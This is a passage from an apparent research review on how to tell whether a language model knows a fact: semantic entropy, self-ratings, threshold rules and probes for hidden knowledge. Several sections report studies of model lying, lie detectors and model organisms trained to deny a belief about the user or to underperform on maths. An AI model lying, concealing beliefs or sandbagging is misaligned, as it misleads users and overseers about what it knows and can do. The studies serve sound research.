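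Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for questions on which the greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. Semantic entropy, one of several detectors they tested on four models, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. Its AUROC can fall below 0.5 because repeated errors have an entropy at or near zero, while some right answers have a higher one.

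Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of spread, so a measure of spread was bound to miss them. How much that matters depends on how common such errors are, and estimates vary widely. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) ran a small pilot with Llama 3 8B on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that all ten samples were identical for about 12 percent of the wrong answers. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some datasets, nearly half of the cases in which every sample agreed were wrong.

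Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) report the highest figures in *From Tokens to Semantics*. They tested four models, including the more recent GPT-5.4, and drew ten samples for most questions at temperature 1. Among the questions a model got wrong, the share where all the samples fell into one group ranged from 39 percent on a set of ambiguous trivia to 99 percent on summaries of financial texts. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on the seven datasets, which ranges from no better than chance to weak.

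Part of that result may come from how Pawar and colleagues sorted the replies. They grouped replies with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, instead of testing whether the replies entailed each other. Two summaries that differ in a single figure can easily end up in the same group. On the financial summaries, standard semantic entropy scored 0.49, while a graded measure computed from the same similarities, with no fixed groups, scored 0.75. The grouping therefore seems to have hidden differences between the replies. The datasets were also small, with 30 to 200 questions each.

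*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, found similar numbers. It ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four open models, and gave every sampling method the same five replies. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66, depending on the model. On maths problems it was close to chance for the two Llama models, although Wang and colleagues had found that agreement on GSM8K was a good guide to accuracy. But Wang and colleagues compared only the final numbers, and sorting whole written solutions by meaning may be much harder.

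*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.812 for a classifier that combined 31 signals. Its evidence is weaker because it tested one model, Mistral 7B, and marked a reply as wrong if its embedding wasn't close enough to that of the reference answer. A right answer in unusual words could therefore be marked wrong.

These studies differ from the 2024 one in their models, number of samples, grouping method and marking, so they can't show which change caused the lower scores. Li, Dai and Li stayed closer to the original set-up, with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and got 0.66 to 0.78. They then trained the models further on varied phrasings of correct answers, which raised the score in most of their tests, to 0.84 in the best case. Entropy therefore depends on both what a model has learned and how much variety training has left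 in its replies.

Consistency is harder to interpret in long replies. The model's input includes the reply so far, so later sentences can agree with an earlier false statement in every sample. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a preprint, examined false claims in long answers from four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first one in a run, and the follow-on claims were nearly four times as numerous. An investigator who resamples only the last paragraph of a disputed reply, keeping the earlier text, may see consistency that the first mistake produced.

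Kim and colleagues found a related weakness when they re-tested 14 detection and correction methods on two models. The detectors gave higher warning scores to questions where the model sometimes admitted it was unsure than to questions where it was confidently wrong. An admission of doubt already warns the reader, so a detector is more useful when it flags confident errors.

Semantic entropy is still useful where errors vary. The simpler version needs only the text of the replies, so anyone with access to a chatbot can compute it, and it can flag doubtful answers that nobody has marked. It is therefore a reasonable filter for a company that wants its product to decline questions it answers unreliably. For repeated errors, a second model is a better check. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating one. But a second model's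 disagreement only suggests that an answer is false, and is no evidence that the first model knew better.

### Asking the model to rate its answer

A more direct approach is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, made this popular. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison, the model receives the question, a list of its own sampled answers and one proposed answer, and must choose whether the proposed answer is true or false. The score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true". Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly.

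P(True) rates a particular answer, which semantic entropy can't do. If a model's answers split 60/40, P(True) could be high for one answer and low for the other. That is closer to what the user in case A claims, but the rating is also a model output, and it is useful as evidence only if high ratings go with right answers.

In the 2024 tests, P(True) scored 0.698 and semantic entropy scored 0.790, though P(True) seemed to improve as models got larger. In the later comparison by Li, Fang and colleagues, a similar self-rating scored 0.68 to 0.77 on question answering and beat semantic entropy with all four models. But on a multilingual multiple-choice test, the self-ratings of the two Llama models were near chance, at 0.50 and 0.52, while semantic entropy scored 0.65 and 0.76. On the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues collected, P(True) scored between 0.53 and 0.75, better than semantic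 entropy but often not by enough to rely on.

Asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers usually works less well than comparing its replies. In tests by Li, Fang and colleagues, stated confidence scored 0.62 to 0.68 on question answering. The probability the model gives to a whole reply can be uninformative too. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by this probability, adjusted for length, PaLM scored 74.1 percent on GSM8K, compared with 74.4 percent without the weights, because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities.

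An AUROC also shows only whether wrong answers tend to get worse ratings than right ones. It doesn't show whether the ratings are calibrated, meaning that answers rated 80 percent likely to be right are right 80 percent of the time. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for the probability that its own answers to trivia and search questions were wrong. The model's estimates missed the actual error rates by 42 percentage points on average, and they ranked right and wrong answers no better than chance.

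Jenane and colleagues then trained the model to give better estimates. For each training question, they sampled several replies, measured their spread, converted it into a probability of error using marked answers, and rewarded the model for estimates close to that probability. The average gap fell to 7 points and the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82. On maths problems, which the training had not covered, the gap was only 3 points but the AUROC was 0.67. This is possible because a model that gave every answer the average error rate would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't pick out the wrong ones.

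The training targets came from the spread of the samples, so they probably share its main fault. If the model always gave the same wrong answer to a question, the samples would have had no spread, the target would have been low, and the training would have rewarded the model for being confident in that answer.

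## How often must a model be right for researchers to say it knows?

Researchers who study lying and forgetting in language models must decide whether a model had a fact before they can count a false answer as a lie or a missing one as forgotten. Most use a threshold rule. They ask a neutral question, with no incentive or instruction to answer falsely, and conclude that the model knows the fact if enough of the replies agree.

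Researchers have no standard rule for deciding when a model knows something. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) needed a rule to separate the facts a model already had from those it lacked, in order to study what happens when further training gives it new ones. The other rules in the table come from research on lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) and *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that look for signs, usually in a model's internal activations, that the model is stating something it believes is false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) also tested such detectors, partly on models trained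 for the study to conceal something.

| Study | Evidence collected | What counts as known or believed | Must the answer be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | 10 greedy answers and 160 samples at temperature 0.5 | Highly known: all 10 greedy answers right. Maybe known: some of the 10 right. Weakly known: none of the 10 right, but at least one of the 160. Unknown: all 170 wrong | Yes |
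| Ren and colleagues | 3 neutral answers, plus 2 to related questions for yes/no facts | All consistent | No |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | 5 samples at temperature 1 | The same answer throughout | Yes |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 10 answers to a multiple-choice question | The same letter 10 times | No |
| Cooney and colleagues, models told to lie | The answer under a neutral prompt | A right answer | Yes |
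| Cooney and colleagues, models trained to lie | The reasoning behind each reply, and behaviour on new tasks | Clear signs of the hidden belief in the reasoning | No |

### Four levels of knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S, a Google model, before it had any training in following instructions. They put four solved questions of the same type before each test question to show the model the expected format. The choice of solved questions can change the answer even under greedy decoding, so they used ten random sets per fact. With each set they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per fact.

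The model named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind every time, so that fact counted as highly known. Asked for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, it sometimes correctly gave Punta Gorda and sometimes gave Belmopan, the national capital, so that fact counted as maybe known. In its greedy answers, it called Scott McGrew a film director or an actor. It gave his real job, journalist, only in sampled answers, so that fact counted as weakly known. Across the dataset, 24 percent of facts were highly known, 23 percent maybe known, 17 percent weakly known and 36 percent unknown.

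The researchers counted the first three levels as known, reasoning that a model which sometimes gives the right answer "must have some association with the relevant fact". This is a very low standard, because one right answer in 170 meets it, and a system can get one by luck if the question has few plausible answers. A system that knew nothing about McGrew and picked at random, with equal odds, among 20 common occupations would name the right one at least once in 160 tries more than 99.9 percent of the time.

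The labels did predict later performance, however. After further training on highly known facts alone, the model correctly answered 98.7 percent of highly known questions in a separate test set, 60.1 percent of maybe known, 9.0 percent of weakly known and 0.6 percent of unknown ones. By this measure, weakly known facts were much closer to unknown facts than to highly known ones.

If the answer is one token long, the scheme counts the facts in cases A and B as highly known, its top level, as long as none of the ten sets of solved questions makes another answer more likely than the right one. If the right answer had a 40 percent chance and a single other answer had 60 percent, the fact would count as weakly known. The top level means that the right answer stays the most likely one when the prompt changes, but it doesn't measure how often a user would receive that answer.

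### Belief as agreement between answers

MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, contains 1,500 scenarios. Each concerns one factual statement, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent, and includes a prompt that gives the model some reason to answer falsely. The researchers define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the listener to accept it as true. They build that intent into the scenarios and don't test for it separately. They define a model's belief as its answer when nothing pushes it to lie, provided this answer is consistent with its replies to related questions.

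The researchers first give the model the pressure prompt and record its reply. They then ask about the same fact neutrally three times and, if it is a yes/no matter, add two indirect questions about related details. Another language model converts each reply into a value for the statement, and a program compares the values. If the neutral answers conflict, or the model has no answer, the researchers record "no belief" and don't count the pressured reply as a lie. They checked the process by labelling 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4 percent of the time.

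The neutral answers don't have to be true. The researchers measure honesty by comparing the pressured reply with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. A model that gives the same wrong poverty rate every time is inaccurate but honest. Among ten well-known models, all now old, the share of scenarios in which the model lied ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2.

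A model that keeps changing its neutral answers is classed as having "no belief" and can't lie by this definition, so a weak model can look honest. The smallest Llama model in the test, with 1 billion parameters, lied in only 13 percent of scenarios, but it held a true belief in only 23 percent. Larger models passed the consistency check more often, so more of their false statements could count as lies. When the researchers excluded the examples without a belief, larger models still tended to lie more, but the trend was weaker.

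### The research definition of a knowing falsehood

Hollinsworth and colleagues use a concept broader than lying, the knowing falsehood. A reply contains one if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. A misleading statement doesn't count if the model believes it. The definition depends only on belief, so a knowing falsehood can even be true if the model's belief was wrong.

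They accept three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a search result that states it;
- the model states it "with high probability" once researchers remove whatever pressure or incentive led it to say the opposite;
- the model did well on training data that it could only have predicted by absorbing the fact.

The paper gives no number for "high probability", but one of its experiments used a threshold. The researchers kept a multiple-choice question from a test called MMLU only if the model chose the same letter in ten out of ten neutral replies. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer and sampled up to 16 replies, looking for one that followed the hint and one that didn't. This left between 197 and 601 questions, depending on the model. The letter chosen in all ten replies did not have to be correct,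 because the experiment was about belief, not knowledge.

Cases A and B don't meet the second condition as Hollinsworth and colleagues wrote it, because that condition compares a reply given under pressure with replies given without pressure, and nothing in the user's prompt invited a false answer. Even if 95 of 100 replies are correct, this condition doesn't show that an error made without pressure was a knowing falsehood. To establish that, the user would have to show that the conversation itself contained the right answer, or argue from the model's training.

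Von Klinski and colleagues measure belief against the "default assistant", the persona a model has when its instructions describe it only as a helpful assistant. A default belief is a position this persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They check for consistency with five samples at temperature 1. They drop any question the model answers falsely, because they want to test whether detectors can recover knowledge the model demonstrably has. They then instruct the model to play a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. If the flat-earther denies that the Earth is round, they count the reply as a lie, even though it fits the role. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. Whether pressure or role-play can change what a model believes is a separate dispute.

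### How hard the rules are to pass

If replies are independent and each has a chance $r$ of being right, the chance that all $n$ are right is $r^n$. The last row gives the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on $r$ after a perfect score. This bound is $0.05^{1/n}$, the rate at which a model would still get all $n$ replies right 5 percent of the time.

| True correct-answer rate | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
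|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Lowest rate a pass leaves possible | 37% | 55% | 74% |

The model in case A passes a three-reply test in more than a fifth of runs, but almost never passes a ten-reply test. The model in case B fails the ten-reply test in 40 percent of runs, although it is nearly always right. At 95 percent confidence, three right answers out of three do not rule out a model that is usually wrong. Ruling out an accuracy below 95 percent at that confidence takes 59 right answers in a row.

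Rules that require only matching answers are a little easier to pass, because a model can also repeat a wrong answer. With two possible answers, case A gives three matching replies in 28 percent of runs, and in nearly a quarter of those the shared answer is wrong. A system that guesses evenly between yes and no gives the same answer three times in 25 percent of runs and five times in 6 percent. This is presumably one reason Ren and colleagues added the two related questions. A system that guesses evenly among four letters would almost never choose the same one ten times, but a model that always picks C when it has no information would do so every time.

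Temperature can matter more than the number of replies. If the answer is one token long, case A passes every test in the table at temperature 0. At temperature 0.5, its rate is 69 percent and it passes the three-reply test in 33 percent of runs, compared with 22 percent at temperature 1.

Some rules combine these requirements. Calderon and colleagues require more than half of eight samples to be right on each of four questions. A model that answers each question correctly 60 percent of the time would pass in about 12 percent of runs.

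Repetition can also make lying look more common. As an extra test, Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if any reply contradicted the model's belief. For GPT-4o, the share of scenarios with a lie rose from 44.5 to 63.0 percent. But a model that states its belief 95 percent of the time under neutral prompts, and is unaffected by pressure, would still contradict that belief at least once in ten tries about 40 percent of the time. Some of the increase may therefore be chance error, though the published figures don't show how much.

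### Beliefs that training put there

For ordinary trivia, Cooney and colleagues told models to lie and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. But they also built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. They trained one type to treat every user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. A neutral prompt can't establish what such a model believes about the user's gender, because the model will deny knowing it.

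A false denial doesn't prove a lie either, because the model may have learned to give it automatically, without believing otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms from earlier work and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For their own models, they read the reasoning behind each reply and kept only the replies whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. In one example, the model reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then told the user it had no information about their gender.

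The training data contained reasoning of this kind, so the model could have been repeating a pattern. To test this, the researchers wrote new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. In one, the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, and the verb ending depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. On average, the two gender models built on Qwen 3.5 27B behaved as intended in 60 percent of such cases, and the two built on Qwen 3.6 27B in 78 percent. Another model organism, which deliberately did badly at maths questions in English, reasoned about doing so on 94 percent of new maths questions.

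Here 60 percent counts as evidence of a belief, while the same rate would almost never pass the ten-reply test. The different standards are partly justified, because a model can believe that the user is a woman and still translate the sentence without using that belief. Even a model that firmly held the belief wouldn't score 100 percent on these tasks. Answering a direct question about a mountain's height, by contrast, requires the model to use what it believes about the height. Before drawing any conclusion from a rate, researchers have to work out what a model that knew would score, as well as what a model that was guessing would score.

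Cooney and colleagues call their checks "only probabilistic evidence" and point out a circularity in them. Anyone who shows that a model believes what it denies has already detected the lie, so a test set built this way contains only lies that some method can detect. Cooney and colleagues sort the possible evidence for a belief into behaviour, internal activations and how the model acquired the belief, and do not claim that any one of these is enough alone.

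### Why researchers discard the doubtful cases

A stricter rule for deciding what a model knows mislabels fewer chance errors as lies. Suppose a lie-detection test starts with 500 facts that a model gets right 60 percent of the time and 500 that it gets right 95 percent of the time, with two possible answers to each question. Suppose also that the pressure to lie has no effect, so any apparent lie is due to chance. If the researchers require three matching neutral replies, they accept about 140 facts from the first group and 429 from the second. About 84 of these 569 facts, or 15 percent, then produce a false "lie". If they require ten matching replies, they accept about 3 and 299, and the share of false lies falls to about 5 percent. The improvement comes almost entirely from removing the facts that the model gets right 60 percent of the time.

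*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses only the ends of the 2024 scale for a similar reason. The paper studies whether teaching a model new facts makes it forget old ones, and it counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered correctly before the training. If the researchers had kept every fact the model once got right, a fact it answered correctly 60 percent of the time would have looked forgotten in 40 percent of retests, even though nothing had changed. They therefore kept only highly known and unknown facts. After standard training that included unknown facts, accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. It held steady when the training included only highly known facts. Because they had dropped the doubtful cases, the researchers could attribute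 the fall to the new facts.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't correct errors in the answer key. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answers in an earlier dataset of supposed lies that models told to avoid helping with something harmful. Its answers differed from the key on 13 percent of the samples labelled honest and 34 percent of those labelled lies. The checking model makes mistakes, but manual spot checks of the exam questions behind the dataset found a comparably high error rate. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer under pressure can be labelled a liar.

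A rule made for this purpose does not define knowledge, because its result depends on how many times researchers ask the question. If every answer must be correct, the same model with a steady rate of 95 percent would pass 86 percent of three-question tests, 60 percent of ten-question tests and only 0.6 percent of hundred-question tests. Different rules can also give conflicting results, since case A could be highly known under the 2024 scheme and have no belief under MASK. Researchers can accept this because they only need the facts that pass to be safe examples, and wrongly discarding a fact does little more than shrink the dataset.

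A user's complaint is about one fact, so nobody can discard that fact for being doubtful. If the model in case B fails the ten-reply test, that is weak evidence that it lacked the answer, because a model that is right 95 percent of the time still fails the test about 40 percent of the time. The label "no belief" has the same weakness, because it covers a model that gave one wrong reply as well as one that was guessing.

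The doubtful cases, the maybe known and weakly known facts, made up 40 percent of the 2024 dataset, more than the highly known facts. When Gekhman and colleagues trained the model on maybe known facts alone, it scored 43.6 percent on the full test, compared with 40.5 percent after training on highly known facts. Most of the gain came from maybe known test questions, where accuracy was 69.9 percent instead of 60.1. Accuracy on weakly known questions was also higher, at 12.1 percent instead of 9.0. The training and test questions covered different facts, so the model can't have learned the test answers during training. The training seems to have made the model better at producing answers it had already partly learned, which is evidence that many of its earlier correct answers to these questions were not just lucky guesses.

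The evidence for lie detectors has the same gap. A detector that works well on questions with ten matching neutral answers has rarely been tested on a question like the one in case A, so its success is weak evidence that it could distinguish a lie from an unlucky sample there.

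## Can a model know an answer that it rarely gives?

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 2 of 100 replies and the same wrong answer in the other 98. It would fail nearly every threshold rule, and a vote over its samples would pick the wrong answer, but it may still have learned the fact. Several research teams have looked for facts that a model stores but rarely states, using the probabilities of answers it didn't give, its internal activations, and its ability to complete passages like those in its training data.

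### Right answers that lose

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while assigning a high probability to Olympia, the right answer. They found that on questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B's most probable token matched the right answer 17.2 percent of the time, and at least one of its five most probable tokens matched 57.9 percent of the time.

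These figures probably overstate what the model had learned, because a token counted as a match if it shared any three consecutive characters with the right answer. A better guide is another experiment by the same team, in which the prompt allowed the model to reply "unsure" and the team then blocked that reply. On questions about the most popular tenth of DBpedia subjects, blocking it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 9.8 to 13.6 percent and Llama 3 70B's from 11.2 to 23.0 percent. Some right answers therefore appeared only when "unsure" was blocked, but far fewer than the token matches suggest. For the 8B model, at least one of the 100 most probable tokens matched on 90.5 percent of these questions.

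Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from a model's activations whether the model's answer was right. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The probe worked best on the activations at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions put to Mistral 7B Instruct, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method that used only token probabilities.

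They also drew 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1 and sorted the errors by pattern. The model was sometimes mostly right with occasional slips. In other cases it repeated one wrong answer at least half the time, gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often, or produced more than ten different answers. Sampling error can put a question in the wrong category. If case A has a single wrong answer, it would meet the team's definition of two competing answers in about 40 percent of 30-answer runs. A model that is right 5 percent of the time would give no right answer in 21 percent of runs, and would then seem unable to answer correctly.

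Orgad and colleagues then let the probe choose one of the 30 answers. This hardly helped on questions the model mostly got right, but it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some of the groups where the model showed no preference for the right answer. They concluded that a model can encode the right answer and still keep giving a wrong one, possibly because training favours likely text over true text.

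### Ranking answers instead of counting them

A probe that chooses well among 30 answers is suggestive, but measuring how much a model leaves unsaid requires a definition of knowledge that applies equally to its replies and its activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed one. (Gekhman was also first author of the 2024 study with four levels of knowledge.) They collect the plausible answers to a question, pair every right answer with every wrong one, and score each answer by some method. The model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

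$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}[S(a) > S(w)]$$

Here $A$ is the set of right answers, including different wordings, $W$ is the set of wrong ones, and $S$ is the score. The term in the sum is 1 if the right answer scores higher than the wrong one and 0 otherwise. Random scores would give a $K$ of about 0.5, and the team calls a $K$ of 1 full knowledge.

The result depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the model's token probabilities, while internal ones can also use its activations. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average $K$ than any external one.

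In one example, the team asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
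| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. When answers are ranked by the probability of generating them, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none. Three of the eight pairs are ranked correctly, so $K$ is 3/8, or 0.375. P(True), the model's own rating of each answer, ranks five pairs correctly. It gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so its $K$ is 1.

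Like a majority vote, $K$ doesn't measure the size of the margin. If case A has one wrong answer, scoring by probability gives a $K$ of 1. A split of 51 to 49 between the right and wrong answers would also give 1, while a split of 40 to 60 would give 0.

The full experiment covered about 1,700 test questions for each of three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions asked whom a person married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician, or who wrote a book. The team chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess and usually unique. For each question, they took one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and another language model graded them. The reference answer was missing from these responses for 64 percent of questions on average, and in those cases the team added it.

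The probe gave a higher $K$ than all three external methods for every model and type of question. On average, its $K$ was 40 percent higher than that of the best external method (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. That figure falls to 7.2 percent when the model must also give the reference answer a probability below 1 percent. No right answers in 1,000 samples means, at 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent, so someone judging by the replies would conclude that the model didn't know these facts.

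Luck probably doesn't explain the 9 percent. The team's marking counts imply that the marriage questions had more than 200 distinct answers each on average. A random ranking of 200 answers would put any given answer first 0.5 percent of the time.

The probe was much less useful for getting better answers. Choosing the candidate it scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2 percent with greedy decoding to 23.7 percent. Accuracy reached 32.0 percent only when the researchers added the missing reference answers to the pool, which requires already knowing the answers.

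### Does the probe find knowledge or add it?

A probe is trained separately, so it could add information that the model lacks. The probe that Gekhman and colleagues used probably didn't add the facts themselves. They trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test. It was also a linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of the activations and can't work out whom an unfamiliar person married.

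The probe could have learned shortcuts. A rule that favoured answers sharing a word with the question would also get all eight Volvo pairs right. In training, the right answers were greedy replies that exactly matched the reference database, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which tends to produce odder text. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise text that looks like a clean database entry, and the never-sampled answers in the test came from the same database.

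A probe may also learn to spot hard questions instead of wrong answers if its wrong examples come mainly from questions the model can't answer. The team did guard against this by training the probe on one right and one wrong answer to each question, and only on questions the model got right under greedy decoding.

The comparison also favours the probe. The definition requires an internal method to beat every possible external one, but the team tried three and trained none of them. P(True) was the best of the three in every setting, but its scores depend on the wording of the prompt, so a better prompt might close part of the gap.

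Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely did better than a method that uses only token probabilities. The exceptions were mostly between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. If a model kept one general internal record of what is true, a probe for it should work across more datasets. Anyone who offers a probe reading as evidence in a dispute would need to show that the probe works on that model and that kind of question, and if the model is closed, only the company could run the probe.

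Even a reliable probe would support a narrower claim than the user's. In the Volvo example, the probe's score estimates the chance that an answer is correct. The right answer scored highest, but its score was 0.465, which means the probe rated it slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

The probe also reads the activations after the model has received both the question and a candidate answer. In the 9 percent of cases, the researchers had to supply the right answer, so the result is closer to recognition than to recall. Someone who can't name the maker of a bus but picks it out of a list knows the answer in one ordinary sense, though we wouldn't say she lied when she first named the wrong company.

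The probe's score of 0.024 for "BMW" is more relevant to a user's complaint, because "BMW" was the answer the model was most likely to give. But a low score may reflect only uncertainty. Gekhman and colleagues point out that knowing an answer is wrong doesn't guarantee knowing the right one.

### Stored but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues consider it an open question whether methods that rely on internal states can show that a model has stored a fact, so they test the model's outputs instead. They take each fact from a Wikipedia passage and count it as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like its training text. For example, one passage about the Scottish band Love and Money stops at the words "along with bassist", and the model must supply the name Bobby Paterson. A second task keeps the passage but ends with a direct question about the bassist.

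A fact counts as encoded if more than half of the eight replies to either task are right. It counts as known only if the model meets the same threshold on all four ordinary questions about it. The researchers tested encoding with thinking, the chain of reasoning before an answer, turned off so that a model couldn't derive a fact it hadn't stored. They tested knowledge with thinking on and off.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
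|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts, although GPT-5.2 encodes slightly fewer. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts, even though they had encoded nearly all of them. With thinking, they still failed to recall 11 to 12 percent.

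Failures were more common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 percent of the encoded facts from the popular pages and 63.3 percent of those from the obscure ones.

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20 percent of those that weren't encoded. This may be because thinking makes replies more varied, which gives a model more chances to hit the right answer at least once. But in most of these models thinking also increased the share of questions answered correctly nearly every time, and variety alone wouldn't do that. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored, though they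 can't fully rule out that the model sometimes infers the answer from other facts.

The Gemma models weren't trained for this kind of thinking, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. With that prompt, the three larger models more often gave at least one right answer across repeated samples, but they were consistently right less often. An investigator who prompts such a model to reason might therefore find a right answer among the samples and mistake extra variety for better recall.

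The majority threshold for encoding is lenient. A model that has narrowed the answer down to two candidates and picks between them at random would get at least five of eight replies right 36 percent of the time, and would pass at least one of the two tasks 59 percent of the time if the tasks were independent. But the researchers also tried stricter thresholds, up to 0.99, which requires every markable reply to be right. At that threshold, such a model would pass less than 1 percent of the time, yet the frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts, so luck can't explain the result.

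The passages could still contain clues. Half of them are at least 100 words long, and a model might infer a name from the surrounding detail even with thinking turned off. The researchers used a language model to try to select only answers that nobody could guess from the passage.

A model can also complete a passage even if it has only stored the wording and can do little else with it. If it can finish the article on Love and Money but can't say who played bass in the band, it has stored the information in a form that is almost useless for answering questions about the band. Calderon and colleagues allow for this by treating encoding as evidence of storage and saying that a model "knows" a fact only when it can state the fact in answer to differently worded questions.

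They also suggest that what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge may be the same thing, stored facts that the right prompt or context could bring out. The two studies used different models and questions, so this is still a conjecture. If it is right, an outsider could look for such facts by changing the prompt, without needing a probe.

### Right in one prompt, wrong in another

Changing the prompt can also make a model miss an answer that it usually gives. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) took one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5 for each question, with three solved questions in the prompt. They treated a fact as known if all six answers were right, then asked again with four altered prompts. The mildest told the model to give factual and precise answers. Another phrased the request in the voice of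 an invented person, a third described a student who only needed to pass a test, and the last put other questions with false answers before the real question.

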